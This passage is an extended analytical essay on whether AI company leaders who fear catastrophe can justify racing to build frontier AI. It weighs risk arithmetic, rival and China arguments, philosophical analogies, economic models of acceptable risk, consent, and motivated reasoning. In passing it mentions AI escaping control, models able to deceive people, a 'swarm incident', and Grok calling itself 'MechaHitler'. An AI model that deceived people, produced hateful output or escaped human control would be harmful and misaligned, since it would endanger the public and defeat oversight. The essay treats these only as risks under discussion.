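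This bias could be real but too small to change the conclusion. If half of the respondents give at least 10% but only a quarter of all researchers would, then worried researchers must have been three times as likely to answer as the rest. That is a large difference for a survey about AI progress in general. Even then, a quarter of the field would give at least 10%, which is still a great many people.

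Another criticism is that being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting what it will do to civilisation. The survey doesn't resolve this, and the leaders have no answer to it either. Researchers' opinions show that the leaders' fears are common among people who understand the technology, but they can't show that 10% is the right number.

### The difference a builder makes

None of these figures settles whether a particular person should build frontier AI. A company head has to choose between two futures, one in which his company builds and one in which it doesn't. What he needs to know is how much the risk differs between them:

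Difference = P(catastrophe if the company builds) − P(catastrophe if it does not)

If the result is negative, building lowers the risk. The other costs and benefits determine how large the reduction must be to justify building.

Suppose the leader whose total is 25% is assuming that his company keeps building. He might believe that it is one of the few companies urging restraint, and that without it the chance of coordination would fall from 25% to 15%. The total risk would then be 27.8% without the company, so building lowers it by 2.8 points. Or he might believe that his company is one of the main reasons the others are racing, and that if it left, the chance of coordination would rise to 35%. The total would then be 22.2%, so building adds 2.8 points. If the catastrophe were extinction, 2.8 points would amount to an average of about 224 million deaths. He could sincerely say "25%" in either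 case, but in the second he should be alarmed by what his own company is doing.

No head of a frontier company appears to have put a number on how much their own company changes the risk. Amodei comes nearest, arguing that Anthropic's existence lowers the overall risk, but he doesn't say by how much. His 10 to 25% is for the total risk. Musk's remark that "it's happening whether I do it or not" would mean his involvement makes almost no difference, if taken as an estimate, though he has also said that two companies sped up AI, and he helped found one of them. Altman and Hassabis have not given a number even for the total risk.

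Christiano has given many other estimates, but he wrote only that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk" and put no figure on the reduction. He is also comparing a careful OpenAI with a less careful one. A careful OpenAI could be much safer than a careless one but still more dangerous than no OpenAI at all.

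## Can building be the right choice for someone who fears the result?

Someone who fears AI can have a good reason to build it, if others would otherwise build it with less care. Amodei made this argument from rivals more fully than any other leader, in four essays he published in 2026. It rests on four premises:

- Somebody will build the technology whether or not this company does.
- The company makes the outcome safer by taking part.
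- Its taking part does not speed up the race so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.
- The same people and money would not do more good elsewhere.

Amodei said in November that Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Simple arithmetic shows how large that reduction would have to be.

### How much safer the company has to make things

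Let q be the chance that others build if the company stays out, and r0 the risk of catastrophe when they do. If nobody builds, AI can't cause a catastrophe, so staying out carries a risk of q × r0. Let r1 be the risk with the company in the race. Building lowers the risk only if:

r1 < q × r0

Suppose r0 is 25%. If others are almost certain to build, with q at 95%, the company has to bring the risk below 23.75%, a cut of more than a twentieth. If q is only 60%, it has to bring the risk below 15%, a cut of more than two fifths.

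The proportions would be the same if r0 were 2%. At a q of 60%, the company would still have to remove two fifths of the risk. So we can't tell from a leader's p(doom) whether he should build, only how much is at stake if he has misjudged the other quantities.

The company's care may lower r1, while its competition raises it. If the risk starts at 25%, and care removes 5 percentage points while competition adds 2.5, r1 is 22.5%. That is low enough to justify building if q is 95%, but much too high if q is 60%.

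### Would somebody else build it?

In January, Amodei called stopping the development of powerful AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. If one company held back, he argued, its rivals would get there "nearly as fast". Even if every democracy stopped, he argued, authoritarian states would continue, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a ban.

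Altman gave a reason for building AI in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk was rich and already feared Google, so Altman may have chosen the reason most likely to appeal to him.

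Musk has recently begun to argue that his taking part could make AI safer. In 2025 he said only that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. By July 2026, according to 赵's Chinese account, *马斯克最新访谈*, he was saying that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that it was better to be inside and influence it. In October he told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that taking part might give him a practical way to correct the technology's course, as translated in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

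Hassabis and Legg have relied on the argument least. Hassabis's call for an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grow suggests that he doesn't expect one careful company to be enough. That isn't a reason for his own company to be in the race, but it doesn't rule one out.

The premise looks strong over short periods. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If Anthropic closed tomorrow, another company would probably match its best model within months.

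But q, the chance that somebody else builds, may be lower if several companies leave together than if only one does. Suppose each of four American companies thinks q is 95% because the other three would keep building. Each then needs to remove only 5% of the risk to justify staying. If all four stopped, q might be 60%, so as a group they would have to remove 40% of the risk. Each company could therefore meet its own threshold even if the four together fell short of theirs.

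Rivals also respond to one another, so q is not fixed. On 12 September, within nine hours of Amodei's call for a slower pace, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Hassabis called the direction correct (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Three days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Posting agreement is easy, and competition law limits what competitors may promise one another, so Amodei wants the government to mediate or at least allow the cooperation. Still, the responses that weekend are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can influence the race.

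Amodei became much more open to a slowdown between January and September. In his January essay, he allowed only for "a slight moderation", which democracies could manage if they denied China advanced chips. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. He said he had changed his view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the swarm incident had alarmed him. Those are reasons to want a slowdown more, but they don't make rivals easier to restrain, so he may have been too quick to call a slowdown untenable in January.

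### How the companies gave one another a reason

DeepMind's founders could hardly have justified their work by pointing to rivals in 2010, when very few people were trying to build human-level AI. They wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems, and Legg considered AI the century's greatest risk even as he worked on it.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the next year Altman and Musk were planning an alternative. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2016 Musk feared a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Altman wanted the new organisation to be careful. In an email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

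The founders soon came to distrust one another for the same reason. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and his fellow founder Greg Brockman. He said they all feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people at nearly everything), but he also feared that the structure Musk wanted would give Musk "unilateral absolute control" of AGI. He told Altman that he and Brockman could not fully trust Altman's judgement either, because they did not understand what Altman wanted.

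Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, having given it about $38 million, and founded xAI in 2023 (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026). In between, Amodei and his colleagues left to found Anthropic because, according to Musk, they had lost trust in Altman's leadership (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). So OpenAI was founded in response to Google, Anthropic in response to OpenAI, and xAI in response to all three. Musk now says that every path in AI leads to faster development.

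AI might not have come much later without the leaders who feared it. Researchers at Google invented the network design behind today's systems in 2017, and somebody would have scaled it up. But Google held its chatbots back until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then hurried one out. At least that part of the race seems to have depended on OpenAI, which its founders created to make AI safer.

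Each founder also has to believe that he is more careful than his competitors. Musk bases his claim on a theory of what makes AI dangerous. He told Isaacson that training a model to accept contradictory statements as true may drive it mad, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to satisfy two conflicting orders. He would give AI a love of truth and curiosity about the universe, so that it finds humanity worth keeping. Amodei relies on careful training, studying what goes on inside models, and being willing to hold a model back.

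If a company leaves the race, its competitors take its place, so its presence helps directly only if it is more careful than they are on average. This cannot be true of all four companies. The least careful one is wrong if it believes this about itself, and if all four are about equally careful, the comparison gives none of them a reason to stay.

The premise that others will build the technology anyway is stronger now than when the founders used it to justify entering the race. In 2015 Altman named one feared rival, and today there are several American ones as well as the Chinese companies. The founders are partly responsible for this, but that doesn't mean they should leave, because people who helped create a danger ought to help reduce it. A critic can fairly call Altman's 2015 argument poor but still has to answer the one Amodei makes in 2026.

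### Does taking part make AI safer?

Amodei answers the problem of the average by arguing that Anthropic changes how the others behave, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, they have to match its practices to attract the best staff, and its public reports on risk help society oversee everyone. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this.

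The example is plausible, but the person offering it has the most reason to believe it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the effect is usually good, but notes that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standard, the "top" of this race, is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, raising every company to that standard wouldn't help enough.

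Amodei wrote that a leading company pulls the others upward with more force, but he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, so it draws others into both races. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can exert this influence from behind the leader, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic doesn't need the best model in the world to do most of the good it claims.

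How much Anthropic has sped up its rivals is unknown. Ortutay reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked at Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers only Anthropic's own speed, and learning how much OpenAI and Google hurried in response would require a similar look at their internal data.

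The harm done by acceleration also depends on when it happens. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have gained little, since the models then could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, so a year of pause would be far more useful now than it would have been in 2023. On this view, Anthropic's early years in the race did the world little harm and helped produce the systems that researchers can now learn from.

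This may be right about research, but lawmakers needed the time too. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complained that AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress may take to act. If lawmakers are so slow, they could have used a few more years. Amodei would reply that most lawmakers saw no reason to act until the models were powerful. That is probably true of many of them, but the few years of lost preparation still count against building.

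Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI is consistent with the arithmetic, because if care makes no difference, r1 is at least as high as r0 and building can't lower the risk. But he could still believe safe AI is possible when there isn't enough time to achieve it, or when Anthropic adds more risk through its effect on the race than its care removes. He has not said that he would stop in either case.

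### China

The strongest reply to the idea of a joint halt is that American companies can't commit Chinese ones to it. In June Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War Marines. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because slowing further would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead.

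Amodei's January essay describes a way to lengthen that lead. In a passage that SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote that China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. If democracies refuse to sell it chips and the machines that make them, they gain a buffer that lets them build AI more carefully. Common legal rules could then govern the races between companies within democracies.

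Competition with China is a stronger reason for the United States to stay ahead than for any one company to race. The country's lead depends on whichever American company is in front. A fourth company adds to that lead through its research and the pressure it puts on the others, but the United States would still have a lead without it.

The argument also depends on which disaster you fear. Who builds powerful AI first matters a great deal if the danger is a dictatorship using obedient AI to dominate other countries. If you fear that AI will escape control, the builder's nationality matters only if it affects how careful the builder is, because an escape in California is as bad as one in Beijing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also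 asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

We also don't know that China would refuse a deal. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody there was having the same change of heart, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. But he thinks it might accept mutual limits if the United States were prepared to threaten supplies to China's AI industry. The United States has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is much less than a slowdown, but it is evidence against treating as settled the January claim that nothing could persuade authoritarian countries to hold back.

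### Influence, and other uses of the same effort

Builders say they need to be at the frontier to influence the rules. In June Amodei credited Anthropic with helping pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures. He also wrote that officials became more open to stronger rules after Anthropic's model Mythos Preview showed what frontier AI could do to computer security. So Anthropic helped persuade governments of the danger by building a dangerous model, though others might have done the same a few months later if his claim about rivals is right.

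Influence has also had limits. In January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures Anthropic was pushing "very hard". People outside the companies can also move lawmakers. After Coxon resigned in September, members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI, though people listened to Coxon partly because he had worked inside two of the companies.

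The same goes for safety research. If researchers can learn what they need only from the most capable models, they need access to those models but don't have to build them. METR's staff studied Anthropic's data and interviewed its employees without making a model of their own. But Anthropic had to give them access, and if there were no safety-minded company at the frontier, there might have been no company willing to do so.

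Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he says he would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a purely domestic plan can't be enough.

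Only governments can negotiate this plan, but a company could campaign for it, and Amodei campaigns for a milder one. The choice between the two plans depends mainly on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a year or two is enough, it makes sense to keep building and use the lead over China to do that work. If it takes ten years, the lead will run out long before the work is finished, and seeking a treaty first looks much better.

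### The bandits and the chemist

Philosophers were debating this excuse well before anyone applied it to AI. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred hungry bandits raiding a village of a hundred people. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans, and the villagers go hungry. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice one missing bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, although the villagers are exactly as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when people cause a harm together, each is responsible for his share, however small.

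This is a good answer to a company that says its own contribution to the race is too slight to matter. It works less well against Amodei, who says his contribution makes things better. A bandit who joined the raid and persuaded the others to leave half the beans would have a defence that Glover's bandits lack.

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is harder to answer. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Four companies that each justify building by saying the other three would build anyway are in a similar position, if a joint halt would have made people safer. But the gunmen could simply have held their fire, while the companies may need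 the law's help and China's cooperation to stop together.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams gave a sympathetic example of the excuse that someone worse would otherwise do the work. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. If only the results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought he would be right to refuse. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory is wrong about what it is to have deep convictions if it treats them as just one more thing to weigh.

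The usual objection is that George protects his own integrity while other people suffer the consequences. If he turns down the post and the zealous chemist's work kills a thousand people who would otherwise have lived, their families will not be consoled that George stayed true to himself. Someone who finds this objection decisive should accept the form of Amodei's argument and examine his premises.

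Those premises are much shakier than George's. George knows who will replace him and what that man is like, whereas no founder of an AI company knew how the field would develop without them. George also helps by doing the work slowly. An AI company can't help that way, because it needs customers, investors and strong models to influence its rivals, so it has to be good at building the systems its leaders fear.

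Another difference is that George wants nothing from the weapons and would be glad to see the laboratory close. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable". Even if every competitor agreed to stop for good, he would still want somebody to build AI, because he thinks it could cure most major diseases within ten years. If he is right about that, the difference works in his favour.

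## Do some leaders think the gamble is worth taking?

A leader who expects AI to cure most major diseases can justify building it without pointing to a reckless rival. He may believe his own warnings and accept the danger because he thinks a good outcome would make up for it. He may have in mind the cures, great wealth, or a much longer life for himself and everyone else, or he may simply want to see it happen.

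To work out how much risk such a person should accept, you need a value for the world carrying on without advanced AI (U0), one for the world if AI goes well (U1) and one for disaster (UD). If p is the probability of disaster, building is worth (1 − p) × U1 + p × UD on average. That beats U0 only if:

p < (U1 − U0) / (U1 − UD)

Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and life as it is now has a value of 1. If success would make life 50% better, U1 is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Amodei's 25% is below that. At 25%, the gamble is worth taking as long as success makes life at least a third better, which is a modest requirement for a technology that might cure cancer.

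### Whose lives count

The threshold falls sharply if future generations count and AI would do nothing for them. Suppose that everyone who might live after us matters a hundred times as much as we do, and that their lives would be equally good with or without AI. Then U0 is 101, U1 is 101.5 and UD is still 0, so the threshold falls from one in three to about one in 200. If success would also make all those later lives 50% better, the threshold goes back up to one in three. But someone who cares mainly about the distant future has little reason to hurry, because later generations would lose very little if we spent a few decades making AI safer first.

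The risk a person should accept also depends on how long they would otherwise live. Suppose successful AI would give everyone twenty more years, and people consider only their own lifespan. Someone with ten years left would live for thirty, so they should accept a risk of death of up to two thirds. A child with eighty years left should accept no more than one fifth.

### Wealth against extinction

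Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, had watched developers such as Altman struggle with a technology they thought both wonderful and dangerous. He did some rough calculations out of curiosity, and the result surprised him, according to SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise*.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner deciding for everyone whether to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everybody each year it runs. The planner should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual spending. The ratio eventually reaches ten because richer people have less use for more money and more reason to stay alive.

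How soon the planner stops the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are, he runs the AI for forty years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that they don't. Economists often assume instead that there is a limit to how much money can improve life. In one version of that assumption, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, he never switches the AI on under either assumption.

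Jones also calculated the largest risk worth taking if humanity runs it only once, at the start:

| What successful AI brings | Every doubling of income worth about the same | Ceiling on the value of money | Ceiling, and money loses value faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

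With that ceiling, a year of American life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7. If later years count for somewhat less, ordinary growth without AI would raise the average future year to about 6.5. The threshold for infinite wealth is therefore (7 − 6.5)/7, or about 7.1%.

Medicine is a much better reason to risk extinction than wealth, unless extra money stays as valuable to people as they get richer. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, so the gain, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life. If the planner gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls when AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% when it brings longer lives, because every later generation enjoys them too.

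Jones calls his own yearly risks "completely made up". He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added a pause to the model and found that some pauses were worthwhile. The planner in the model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is far worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

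The model also implies that rich people should be much less willing to take the gamble than poor people, because extra money would benefit them less. The heads of AI companies are among the richest people alive. If they are gambling for wealth, the gamble makes sense only on behalf of the poor, and only if the poor receive a good share of the gains.

### Longer life for people alive today

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the danger of AI, so his latest paper surprised some admirers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too if nothing changes.

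He assumes that superintelligence could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. A person whose yearly chance of dying stayed that low would live about 1,400 years on average, whereas people now alive have about 40 years left. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, (1 − p) × 60 would have to be more than 40, so the threshold would be one third, as in the first example above.

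Bostrom also calculates how long to delay a launch while safety work lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 25% and halves every year, the best wait under his basic formula is just under three years, when the risk will be about 3%. If safety work removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is still just under three years, but the risk at launch is nearly 19%. If it removes only a fiftieth each year, the best choice is to launch at once. Most of the waits remain short when he adds refinements such as caution about risk and a preference for earlier benefits. He advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before releasing it, since researchers learn most about safety from the real system.

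The formula overstates the harm of waiting because Bostrom converts "forty years left on average" into a steady one-in-forty chance of dying each year. Across the world's population, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the actual number is 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. With the real death rate, the formula gives an optimal delay of more than four years if the risk halves every year, and more than ten if it falls by a tenth a year.

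Bostrom's conclusion also depends on counting only people alive now. He showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely. He left that side of the question for later work, which he wrote in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "might never get done". In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only people alive now, and that he was working out what one part of a fuller view implies.

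Jan Kulveit objected there that, besides healthy years, existing people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours hurrying, and that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. When someone else cited climate rules and nuclear waste planning as signs that governments care about people not yet born, Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for the current population. This spending is evidence that people care less about the distant future than about themselves, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction.

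Another commenter pointed out that AI could do something worse than kill everyone, such as letting a few powerful people dominate the rest forever. If disaster is as bad as life today is good, UD is −1 and the one-third threshold falls to one fifth. Others asked why people shouldn't pursue longer lives through ordinary medical research instead, and Bostrom agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence.

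Jones and Bostrom between them find acceptable risks ranging from less than 1% to more than 99%, depending on assumptions that thoughtful people disagree about. A leader who has already decided to build can easily find assumptions that make the risk acceptable.

### What the leaders say they hope for

Amodei hopes mostly for medical advances, where the case for gambling is strongest. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* centres on fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade. In early 2026 he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could approve them, and that people in poor countries would not get the cures (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*). But in the same interview he wanted much stronger safety laws, and by September he was asking for an extra year or two, like Bostrom's patient who puts off the operation until a better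 surgeon is available.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised Bostrom's paper in February under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). The heading describes Bostrom's view, which Clark may not share.

Altman's tolerance for "some bad things happening" is consistent with his refusal to gamble with humanity if he really thinks the odds of extinction are "very low". Scientific curiosity may also be part of the appeal, as it was for Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and spoke of "technically sweet" problems. In 2019 Altman echoed another Oppenheimer remark, saying that "technology happens because it is possible".

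Musk's wish to be alive to see what AI does, even if it turns out badly, fits this explanation best. While presenting his company's new model, Grok 4, in July 2025, he said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome. In the formula, UD is above zero for him, since even a disaster would be worth watching. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk's staff were still cleaning up after Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on his social network the day before the presentation. "Reconciled" could also mean that he was resigned to something he couldn't prevent, in which case the remark is an example of the argument from rivals.

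### The people nobody asked

A gamble with good odds can still be wrong if you are staking other people's lives. Bostrom's heart patient decides about his own operation, but the head of an AI company would be choosing for eight billion other people. Jones's planner also chooses for everyone. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* also assumes that society can make this decision collectively, which it calls "a big if!".

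Consent matters more here because people's interests conflict. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. By that reasoning, a healthy billionaire has less reason to hurry than most people, unless he wants what Bostrom calls "glory, profit, influence".

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the gamble. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. That is a guess, though he also cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want AI development to slow down.

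People would also need to know how many gambles they were agreeing to. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, which he called his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

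The usual reply is that people will also die during a delay, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it. If AI could end all death the moment it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to 62 million deaths, about 0.8% of humanity. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. The actual number of deaths would be much smaller, because new treatments take years to reach people, as Amodei's own worries about drug approval suggest. A late cure would also still help everyone born afterwards, while extinction would leave nobody to help. The deaths are a good reason to ask people soon whether they accept the risk, but they don't remove the need to ask, just as a surgeon who is sure that a patient will die without an operation still needs the patient's permission.

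### If every rival stopped

The argument that rivals will build AI anyway fails if the rivals stop, but a leader who accepts the gamble for its benefits would keep building. He might go more slowly, since without competitors he could wait for safety work to lower the risk. But he would oppose a permanent halt because it would mean never getting the cures he hopes AI will bring.

Musk comes closest to thinking the gamble is worth taking, since he probably wouldn't press a button to stop AI. Amodei would also want somebody to build AI if every competitor gave it up, but only while he believes that safe AI is possible. Altman says he is prepared to stop if he has to. None of them has had to choose, because no rival has stopped.

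## Could money and ambition be shaping what they believe?

The reasons for building AI depend on quantities that nobody can measure, such as how likely rivals are to build it anyway and how good the world would be if AI went well. Someone who wants to build it can settle on convenient estimates without noticing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

### How people come to believe what suits them

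Suppose an engineer who fears AI has the chance to found an AI company. He would like it to be true that founding it is the responsible thing to do. He looks for reasons in favour and finds some good ones, such as that his rivals are careless and that China won't wait. When a friend objects, he searches hard for a flaw in the objection. Once the case seems convincing, he stops looking and starts raising money. His reasons may all be true, but he would have found different ones if he had wanted the opposite conclusion.

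This engineer isn't lying, because he believes what he tells the press and would say the same to a friend or in his diary. A private email can expose a liar, who may tell a friend the truth, but it won't expose someone who has convinced himself.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gathered the evidence for this process in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The difference appeared only when the article described the danger as serious, and it did not appear among men, whom the article did not concern. Kunda concluded that people's wishes affect which facts they remember and how strictly they judge them, but that people still need a justification they think would satisfy an impartial observer.

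Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) that people also stop looking for evidence sooner when they like what they have found. They had students test their own saliva with a paper strip that never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant an enzyme deficiency waited longer for a change than those who believed it meant good health, and more of them tested themselves again.

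Kunda's caffeine study is a reason to doubt the argument that an AI leader must be thinking straight about extinction because he and his children would die too. The women who were in most danger if the article they read was right were the ones who resisted it.

### Bargainers and auditors

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews experiments on how taking a side affects people's sense of what is fair. In these experiments, pairs of students played the two sides of a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist injured in a collision sought $100,000 from a driver. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before bargaining, each privately wrote down a fair settlement and guessed the judge's award, with a cash bonus for a close guess. On average, the students playing the motorcyclist put the fair figure about $17,700 higher than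 those playing the driver.

The researchers then varied when the students learned which side they were on. When students knew before reading the evidence, their guesses about the judge's award differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they found out afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and only 6% failed. Most of the bias therefore arose while they were reading. The heads of AI companies knew about the danger before they took a side, but most of the evidence on what a careful company can do about it has appeared since.

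Warning students about the bias did not help, and they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. Having them list the weaknesses in their own case did help, cutting the failure rate from 35% to 4%. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure", as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports. Such a promise may help him resist an angry investor, but the students showed the bias without feeling any pressure.

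Students with a few dollars at stake are a poor model of a man who has thought about AI for more than a decade. But Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving bias among experienced negotiators, the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The researchers asked both sides which nearby districts were comparable to their own. Teachers in the districts the unions named earned about $700 a year more than those in the districts the boards named. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed most.

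Auditors are closer to the leaders' position, since they make expert judgements on unclear questions for whoever hires them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore, reports an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for an outside firm that did business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts, although they earned nothing by doing so.

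Real payments can have a much larger effect. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the researchers' own checks found that 59% did. When the researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, false passes fell by about 80%. Many of the first group were surely lying, so the study is better evidence about what people report than about what they believe.

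These studies make some bias among AI leaders likely, but we can't tell from them how large it is. Chief executives face much more public criticism than the students did, which may reduce their bias, since Kunda found that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to others. But executives get less feedback from events than auditors do. An auditor who approves bad accounts may see the company collapse within a few years, whereas nobody will learn whether building superintelligence was a mistake until somebody has built it.

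### What the leaders stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and trading began on the 19th. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks handling the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

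Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion the day after the listing, and sold others for about $280 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. Anthropic's filing with the regulator describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

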